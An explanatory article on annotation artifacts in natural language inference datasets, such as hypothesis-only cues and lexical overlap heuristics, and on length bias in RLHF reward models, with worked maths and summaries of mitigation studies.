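# Annotation artifacts in language tasks and length bias in reward models

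## Background: inference tasks, reward models and symmetry

Models that classify or score text learn from examples, which often contain regularities that help predict the label but are not what the model is meant to learn. Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference (NLI), where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. A *cue* is a measurable property of a text, such as its length or the presence of the word "not", that correlates with the label. A cue becomes a *shortcut* when a model relies on it instead of what it was meant to learn, and so fails where the correlation does not hold. *Annotation artifacts* are cues that entered the dataset through the way people wrote or labelled the examples.

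*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes an NLI example whose first sentence, the premise, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The second sentence, the hypothesis, is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The correct label is "contradiction", because selling sticks involves taking money for them. But a classifier that outputs "contradiction" for every hypothesis containing "not" also gets this example right, without using the premise.

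The same thing can happen when people compare answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements of many language models' output. The question was who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added advice about checking recent sources. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct. It was also longer, at 33 words to two, so a rule that always picks the longer answer would agree with the judge without using any information about South Africa.

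### Natural language inference

An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of three labels:

- **Entailment:** the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is.
- **Neutral:** the hypothesis might be true.
- **Contradiction:** the hypothesis is definitely false if the premise is true.

The bamboo seller example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the corpus, which contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. About 2,500 online workers read photograph captions without seeing the photographs and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The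 pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Workers wrote all three kinds of hypothesis for every caption, so the label cannot be predicted from the premise alone. But nothing in the design keeps hypotheses from differing by label, and a classifier given only the hypothesis predicts the label far better than chance.

The correct label depends partly on convention. Bowman and colleagues discuss the premise that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they describe different events. SNLI mostly avoids this problem by having both sentences describe the same scene. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs, and all five agreed for 58%. The "intended rule" in NLI is therefore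 a pattern of human judgement that is unclear in some cases, and nobody can write it down as a formula to check a model against.

### Why low training error does not rule out a shortcut

Training a classifier usually means adjusting it to make its average error on the training examples small. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ examples, the quantity to minimise is

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

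where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty for the gap between the classifier's output and the label. The classifier enters this formula only through its outputs on the training inputs. If two rules give the same outputs there, they have exactly the same $R$, however differently they arrive at them and however much they disagree elsewhere.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A simple neural network learned location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance once the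 experimenters broke the link between location and shape. Testing on held-out data from the same source would have missed this, because those data contain the same correlation. Distinguishing the rules requires a test set in which cues such as location do not predict the label.

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) give a text example in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*. They imagine a classifier that predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes. Hospitals differ in how often they see a condition and in writing style, including the boilerplate at the top of each note. The boilerplate therefore predicts the diagnosis in the training data but not at a new hospital, so the classifier's accuracy drops there.

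Exact ties are rare in practice. Many contradictions contain no negation, so the intended rule should have lower error than the "not" rule. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) give a reason why training might not find the intended rule anyway. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. It splits the output into components, and in the simplest setting the error along component $i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the training time and $\lambda_i$ the component's eigenvalue. Components that line up with large clusters of similar examples have large eigenvalues. If most examples share a cue, the cue defines the large clusters, and the network fits it first.

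The imbalance can outlast training. For a linear network, and clusters whose centres lie in perpendicular directions, Lim and colleagues derive the size of the weight that the finished network gives to a cluster's direction:

$$w = \frac{\pi m}{s + \pi m^2}$$

Here $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. With $m = s = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the clusters are very tight, with $s$ close to zero, both weights are near 1. The proofs cover only linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network. The shortcut features predicted the label less well than the intended ones but lined up better with the components that the network learns fastest. Their experiments used images, so this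 mechanism is plausible for text but not established.

### Reward models and the two uses of a score

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool where a program can't check the answers, and Lambert associates it above all with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

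The data consist of *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a record of which one the judge preferred. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

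where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

A simple calculation shows how a cue such as length can enter the score. Let the reward be $r = a c + b l$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $l$ is the answer's length in some unit. If the preferred answer in every training pair is correct and $k$ units longer, as in the South African example, the score difference is always $a + kb$. A model that rewards only length can then fit the data as well as one that rewards only correctness. Gradient descent starting from $a = b = 0$ raises $b$ $k$ times as fast as $a$, so $b = ka$. In a new pair where the wrong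 answer is $k$ units longer, its lead over the correct answer is $kb - a = a(k^2 - 1)$, which is positive whenever $k$ is greater than 1. Whether the model picks the long wrong answer therefore depends on the scale on which it represents length, and in a real network nobody chooses that scale.

Once trained, the reward model has two main uses. The simpler is *best-of-N*, which draws $N$ answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. Any score can be used, even a crude one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran best-of-8 with length as the reward, keeping the longest of eight answers.

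The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, now called the *policy*, so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Pure maximisation tends to go wrong, because the policy can drift far from sensible text and exploit the reward model's errors. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage:

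$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes, on average over prompts $x$, the expected reward for its answers $y$ minus $\beta$ times its distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the distance penalty.

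This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. The bracket becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Its first term doesn't depend on the policy, and its second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

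So the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, up to the constant. Small errors in the reward can therefore change the policy a lot. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model gives the longer one an extra 0.1. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, the optimum multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $\exp(2.5)$, or about 12. With 0.12, a stronger penalty that they also tried, the factor is 2.3. Practical algorithms only approximate the optimum, so these figures may overstate the effect in a given run. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect of the 0.1 error, but it reduces the effect of rewards for real differences in quality by the same factor, since the penalty contains no term for quality.

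A single output rarely shows which property earned the reward. In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, a multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, and its answer was a full paragraph long. The change could reflect a reward for accuracy, for length or for both.

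### Groups, orbits and invariance

With images, a designer can sometimes remove a cue by construction. For example, a program that sorts photographs of galaxies by shape should give the same classification when a photograph is rotated, because galaxies have no canonical orientation, as Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) point out in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*.

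The rotations of a picture form a *group*, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. A group has four properties. Combining two members gives another member (a turn of 90° followed by one of 180° is a turn of 270°). Combining three members in order gives the same result whether one combines the first two or the last two first. One member, the identity, changes nothing (a turn of 0°). Every member has an inverse that undoes it. The turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a small group on their own, which is convenient because a program has to interpolate between pixels for other angles.

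A *group action* is a rule that assigns an input $gx$ to each member $g$ of the group and each input $x$. The identity must leave $x$ unchanged, and applying one member and then another must have the same effect as applying their combination. The *orbit* of $x$ is the set of all inputs $gx$, here the same galaxy in every available orientation. A function $f$ is *invariant* if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every $g$ and every $x$, which means that $f$ is constant on each orbit.

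We can build such a function from any scoring function by averaging its scores over all four orientations of the photograph. Turning the photograph by 90° first only changes the order of the four scores, so their average stays the same.

Suppose that, by accident, every spiral galaxy in the training set has a vertical long axis and every elliptical one has a horizontal long axis. An unconstrained network could then separate the two classes perfectly by orientation, as the network in the toy dataset did by location. An invariant network cannot use this cue. Let $\theta(x)$ be the angle of the long axis, and suppose that the output depends on this angle alone, $f(x) = h(\theta(x))$. Rotating the picture by an angle $\alpha$ changes $\theta$ by $\alpha$, so invariance requires $h(\theta + \alpha) = h(\theta)$ for every rotation in the group. If the group contains all rotations, $h$ must be constant,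 so a rule based on orientation gives every galaxy the same answer. If it contains only the four quarter-turns, $h$ can vary within a quarter-turn but must give vertical and horizontal the same value, so it still cannot separate the two classes. This holds for any training data, because the constraint removes the shortcut from the set of functions that training can reach.

Training a network on rotated examples gives a weaker guarantee of invariance than building the symmetry in. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on handwritten digits in four orientations. Accuracy was 94.6% with built-in invariance and 94.0% with learned invariance. But on a measure of how much the raw outputs change when the digit is rotated, the built-in version scored 0 and the learned version 98.6. The learned invariance also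 degraded quickly as inputs moved away from the training distribution. On galaxies, Pandya and colleagues' best symmetric network reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Symmetry doesn't explain the whole gap, because a version built on the trivial group, which contains only the identity, also beat the ordinary network.

A symmetry excludes only the cues that its transformations change. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) describes a competition-winning model designed to exploit rotational symmetry. The model still used colour to predict shape, even though the organisers had thinned out the most common colour-shape combinations to discourage this. The symmetry must also hold for the task. Moskalev and colleagues left the digit 9 out of their data because a 9 turned upside down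 is a 6.

Using a similar constraint to stop a model from treating a word, a length or a tone as a cue would require a set of text transformations that change the cue, can be combined and reversed as rotations can, and leave the correct answer unchanged. Deleting "not" from the hypothesis about the bamboo seller does not meet the last condition, because the edited sentence no longer contradicts the premise.

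## Guessing the label from the hypothesis alone

A *hypothesis-only classifier* predicts the NLI label without seeing the premise. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so such a classifier can score well above one third only if the hypotheses themselves differ by label. Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

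They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a later corpus for which workers wrote hypotheses in much the same way. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), its premises came from nine sources of written and spoken American English instead of photograph captions. MultiNLI has one test set from the same genres as its training data ("matched") and one from other genres ("mismatched"). FastText scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, while always guessing the most common label scored about 35% on each. The cues are weaker than in SNLI, but they still help predict labels in genres absent from the training data.

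### How writing habits became cues

There is an easy way to write a hypothesis for each label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which leaves out most of the caption's detail. The neutral hypothesis added a motive, "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one used the word "not".

Gururangan and colleagues found these habits throughout the corpus. Entailed hypotheses tend to use generic words, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and to replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral ones tend to add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't mention, often a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". Contradictions often contain "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because many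 of the photographs show dogs.

Saying that someone is asleep is an easy way to contradict a caption, because the captions mostly describe people doing things that a sleeping person isn't doing. The concurrent study *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) listed ten frequent words that strongly indicated contradiction in SNLI. Three referred to sleeping, and four more were "Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty".

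Gururangan and colleagues think the examples in the instructions primed the workers to develop these habits. The entailed example, "There are animals outdoors", replaces dogs with animals and a field with the outdoors, and drops the number of dogs. The neutral example ends with a purpose, "to catch a stick", and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving other workers different examples.

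Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. This may be because workers added details to write neutral hypotheses and removed them to write entailed ones. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

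### How much a single word gives away

To find the words most tied to a label, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). For a word $w$ and a label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log\frac{p(c\,|\,w)}{p(c)}$$

where $p(w,c)$ is the probability that word and label occur together, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are their separate probabilities. PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label and positive when the word makes the label more likely.

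Take an invented word that occurs in 5% of contradictions, 0.1% of entailed hypotheses and 0.1% of neutral ones. If the three labels are equally common, then

$$P(\text{contradiction}\,|\,\text{word}) = \frac{5}{5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 96\%$$

The PMI is $\log(0.96/0.33)$, or about 1.06 with natural logarithms. The maximum for three equally common labels is $\log 3$, about 1.10.

The word almost determines the label when it occurs, but it occurs in only 1.7% of hypotheses. A classifier that outputs "contradiction" when the word is present and "entailment" otherwise would be right 35.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for blind guessing. FastText's 67% accuracy must therefore come from many cues. The real word lists are consistent with this, since none of the top five contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's.

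A rare word can get the maximum PMI by luck, for example if it occurs five times, always in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to each raw count. The word's counts then become 105 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, so its estimated probability of contradiction drops from 100% to 34%. In a corpus of SNLI's size, the estimate for the invented word above would still be 94%.

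Phrases can predict the label better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI for patterns of up to three words with gaps between them. Of the hypotheses containing "in this picture", 96.4% were entailed, and 85.2% of those mentioning "video games" were contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier given only these patterns reached 64.4%, close to fastText, while one given single words reached 60.2%. A phrase's frequency is a poor guide to how strongly it predicts the label. The lists in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) include "a man", which occurs 65,744 times and goes with entailment in 37% of cases, barely above chance, while "a human" occurs 1,236 times and goes with entailment in 93%.

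### Datasets that nobody wrote to order

If the writing task caused the cues, datasets built in other ways should have fewer of them. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on six of the ten, including two where it did no better than that baseline.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Most common label |
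|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences; people labelled the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photograph captions; people labelled the pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| FN+ | A program replaced one word of the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
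| SPR | Templates filled in from linguistic annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The hypothesis-only model's proportional gains over always guessing the most common label are largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two corpora whose workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Accuracy doubles on SNLI and rises by more than half on MultiNLI, compared with about a third on SPR, though SPR's gain in percentage points is slightly larger than MultiNLI's. The proportional gains support the explanation that the cues come from workers' writing habits, but SPR and FN+ show that cues can also arise without those habits.

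In FN+, the program sometimes chose a bad paraphrase and produced a sentence such as "That is the way the system creations", so broken grammar became a sign of non-entailment. Poliak and colleagues examined samples of 50 hypotheses. Among those that the classifier labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones.

In SPR, hypotheses have forms like "X was sentient", and the classifier correctly accepted this for experts and rejected it for a campaign. It even beat the best published result on the dataset, 80.6%, which came from systems that could use the premise. A model that answers from the fact that campaigns aren't sentient is using world knowledge rather than a quirk of the annotation, but it still isn't doing the task, which is to relate two sentences.

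### Easy and hard test examples

A cue in the data is harmless if models with access to the premise don't rely on it. To check whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into *Easy* examples, which fastText had labelled correctly, and *Hard* examples, which it had not. They trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time on full premise-hypothesis pairs. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

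The gap is good evidence that the models used the cues, but it doesn't measure how much they relied on them. A model that only reproduced fastText's guesses would score 0% on the Hard part, so DIIN clearly used the premise too. Some Hard examples may be difficult for reasons unrelated to any cue, for example because people disagree on the label.

Liu and colleagues used their patterns to split the examples more sharply, counting a hypothesis as hard only if every strongly predictive pattern in it pointed to a wrong label. One premise describes a bare-chested man pushing his head and arm through a toilet seat ring. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The label is entailment, but "no" suggests contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" suggests neutral (82.4%). InferSent, a sentence-encoding network from 2017, scored 97.2% on easy examples and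 58.9% on hard ones. RoBERTa, which had learned from large amounts of text before its NLI training, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. Pretraining narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23.

Models also learn the cues from a small fraction of the training data. ESIM, another network in the comparison, scored 94.6% on easy examples after training on a random 4% of SNLI, about 22,000 pairs. It scored 48.9% on hard examples, which rose to 68.2% when it trained on the full set. This resembles Lim and colleagues' account, in which a network first fits the cues that many examples share, although this experiment varied the amount of data and not the training time.

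### Why deleting the easy examples doesn't work

Removing the Easy examples from the training data is the obvious remedy, but it can create new cues. Suppose we delete every contradiction that contains the invented word from the PMI example. The word now occurs only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and $P(\text{contradiction}\,|\,\text{word})$ falls from 96% to zero. A model trained on the remaining data can learn that the word rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues expect the same for "no", which would become a sign of the other two labels if the contradictions containing it were removed.

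Gururangan and colleagues also object that easy examples often teach real inferences. A model has to learn somewhere that a dog is an animal. The problem is the proportions of these examples, not an error in any one of them, so the researchers suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead of removing it.

Liu and colleagues replied that filtering by phrase can keep most uses of the individual words. They removed the training examples that contained patterns at least 80% predictive of one label, which left about two thirds of SNLI. For the three models they retrained, accuracy on hard examples rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Lowering the threshold to 50% left only 4% of the data, and ESIM's overall accuracy dropped to 65.3%, compared with 76.8% when it was trained on a random sample of the same size.

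Balancing the labels for each hypothesis requires new text. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a language model writes new premises for an existing hypothesis. For a contradiction, it has to describe a scene in which the hypothesis is physically impossible. If every hypothesis occurred equally often with each of the three labels, a hypothesis-only classifier could do no better than chance. However, the premises could then contain cues to the label, because the model writes each one to fit a particular label.

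Another option is to change the task given to human writers. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports lower hypothesis-only scores for several alternative writing tasks than for the standard one. However, the datasets were small, and the lower scores may just reflect lower-quality data.

### Changing the training objective

Other researchers have left the data unchanged and tried to stop the model from using the cues. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, illustrate the problem with strings of letters. The premise is "a" or "b", and it entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis also has a "c" at the end. An ordinary network learned to predict entailment from the "c", and its accuracy was 50% on test data without the "c".

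Their remedy starts from a different goal. Instead of the probability of the label, consider the probability of the premise $P$ given the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. Nobody can predict the premise well while ignoring how it relates to the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P\,|\,y,H) = \log p(y\,|\,P,H) + \log p(P\,|\,H) - \log p(y\,|\,H)$$

Belinkov and colleagues treat the middle term on the right as a constant. The first term is the ordinary training objective. The last term is new and penalises the model to the extent that the hypothesis alone predicts the label.

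To estimate this penalty, a second classifier learns to predict the label from the output of the hypothesis encoder, the part of the network that turns the hypothesis into a list of numbers. At the same time, training adjusts the encoder to make the second classifier do worse. Training two parts of one system with opposed objectives is called *adversarial training*. With a strong enough penalty, the network solved the letter task perfectly.

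The gains were smaller on real sentences. Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other sets. Accuracy rose on nine of them, but by less than two points on eight of those, and it fell by an average of 1.1 points on SNLI itself. It also fell by 1.75 points on SNLI's Hard examples, where a model free of the cues should have gained. Liu and colleagues got a larger effect by giving extra weight to examples with their patterns in one part of the training and to examples without them in another. InferSent's accuracy on hard examples rose from 58.9% to 67.3%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.9%. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the encoder needs to preserve a word like "not" so that the network can compare the hypothesis with the premise. The same word helps the second classifier guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

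*Product-of-experts* training avoids this conflict by leaving the encoder's contents alone. It begins with a finished hypothesis-only classifier and trains the main model in combination with it:

$$\hat p(y) \propto p_{\text{bias}}(y\,|\,H)\; p_{\text{main}}(y\,|\,P,H)$$

Training fits the product $\hat p$ to the labels, but the main model makes predictions alone at test time. Suppose the correct label is contradiction, the hypothesis-only classifier gives it 90%, and the main model gives each of the three labels one third. The product then also gives contradiction 90%. The training signal for the correct label is one minus the product's probability for that label, so it is 0.10, compared with 0.67 if the main model trained by itself. If the hypothesis-only classifier had given the correct label 5%, the signal would be 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the hypothesis-only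 classifier gets wrong.

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) gives each training example a weight that shrinks as the hypothesis-only classifier's confidence grows. This serves a similar purpose to multiplying probabilities, though the formula doesn't multiply them as the title suggests. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier on 45.0% of examples, down from 49.9%. On 150 test pairs with negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

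A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only classifier exactly as often as that classifier is right, so the main model's 45% agreement should be compared with the classifier's accuracy. Mathew gives that accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. If all the results come from the same classifier and test set, only the lower figure is possible, because two models that are right 57.7% and 89.1% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of examples. At 45.8%, the main model's agreement is close to that of a perfect model. But fastText reached 67% on SNLI, so Mathew's classifier missed many of the cues, and training against it provides little evidence about the ones it missed.

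### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write such datasets more cheaply than online workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained text model. The classifiers were 72% accurate on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's.

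In a sample of 300 pairs from each dataset, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so a check of label quality would have favoured the dataset with the stronger cues. GPT-4's hypotheses lacked variety. "Swimming" occurs in roughly a third of its contradictions, and "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times. A longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), found that a simple classifier using just ten words could exceed 60% accuracy on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

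GPT-4 also shared many of the workers' habits. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, well above its 72% on new human ones. Several of the telltale words came from the instructions: "There" for entailment, "catch" for neutral and "couch" for contradiction. This fits the suspicion that the examples had primed the human workers, although language models are known for copying from their prompts and people may do so less. The three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety, but the problem arises whenever a writer has a favourite way of producing each label, even if the writing is good.

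### Answering from memory instead of the premise

A large language model can do NLI from a prompt with a few worked examples, without any training on SNLI. This gives it much less opportunity to learn one dataset's habits, but it can still neglect the premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested models for *attestation bias*, the tendency to accept a hypothesis because it is familiar or true.

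They first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. For the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas, the premise that he was governor of Texas became that he resided there. The new premise seldom entails the hypothesis (9.6% still did in a manual check), so the correct answer is almost always to reject the inference. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to accept it when they had labeled the hypothesis true. Instructions to ignore outside knowledge made little difference.

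Names seem to trigger the memory. With the original names, GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 92.3% of the valid inferences in the dataset. When McKenna and colleagues substituted other well-known names of the same type, that fell to 55.3%, even though the inferences were still valid. A place that exports tons of something exports that thing, whether the place is India or Helsinki. They also compared pairs where the truth of the hypothesis suggests the right label with pairs where it suggests the wrong one. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first kind and 10.8 on the second, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

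The result looks like that of a hypothesis-only classifier, but *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the causes differ. A hypothesis-only classifier learns from artifacts in a labelled dataset, whereas attestation bias comes from pretraining on general text, the only training LLaMA and PaLM had received. Cleaning up an NLI dataset would therefore not remove this bias. It also matters outside NLI. For example, a model answering questions about a company's rulebook may give a rule it memorized from elsewhere.

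McKenna and colleagues found that verb frequency is another cue. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and inference often goes from specific to general. For example, if someone whispers to you, they talk to you. A model can therefore do fairly well by accepting an inference whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb. This rule uses both sentences, but only their word frequencies.

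Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested how further training affects models' use of this cue. They split a test set into pairs where the frequency rule gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one, and scored models by the area under a curve (AUC), where 100 is perfect. LLaMA-3-8B scored 74.0 on the first group and 61.7 on the second. They then trained it on inferences that were valid but contrary to fact, so that memory wouldn't help. Its scores rose to 85.2 and 62.5, with nearly all of the improvement on pairs where the rule works. LLaMA-3-70B, the largest model in the study, started with higher scores and changed less, but its gap also widened, from 13.7 points to 15.6.

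## Word overlap taken for entailment

The verb-frequency rule compares a premise and a hypothesis without using their grammar. A better-studied cue of this kind is *lexical overlap*, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a model that treats full overlap as entailment gets this pair right. Swapping "judge" and "actor" in the premise leaves the overlap unchanged, but the hypothesis no longer follows. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue, because computing overlap requires both sentences.

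### Three nested heuristics

McCoy and colleagues describe three heuristics that a model might learn in place of inference. A model using one of them treats every hypothesis of a certain kind as entailed by the premise.

| Heuristic | Hypotheses it accepts | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence built from the premise's words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
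| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of the premise's words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

A constituent is a unit such as a clause or a noun with its modifiers. "The actor slept" is a constituent of the last premise. "The lawyer danced" is not a constituent of the sentence about the senator, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and "danced" belongs with "the senator".

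The heuristics are nested because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore accepts all six hypotheses in the table, while a model that follows only the constituent heuristic would make just one of the three errors.

### Why the training data reward them

McCoy and colleagues counted the MultiNLI training examples that support or contradict each heuristic. Among hypotheses that use only words from their premise, they found 2,158 labelled "entailment" and 261 with another label, so a model that always answers "entailment" for these pairs is right 89% of the time. The subsequence heuristic has 1,274 supporting examples and 72 contradicting ones, and the constituent heuristic has 1,004 and 58, so both are right about 95% of the time.

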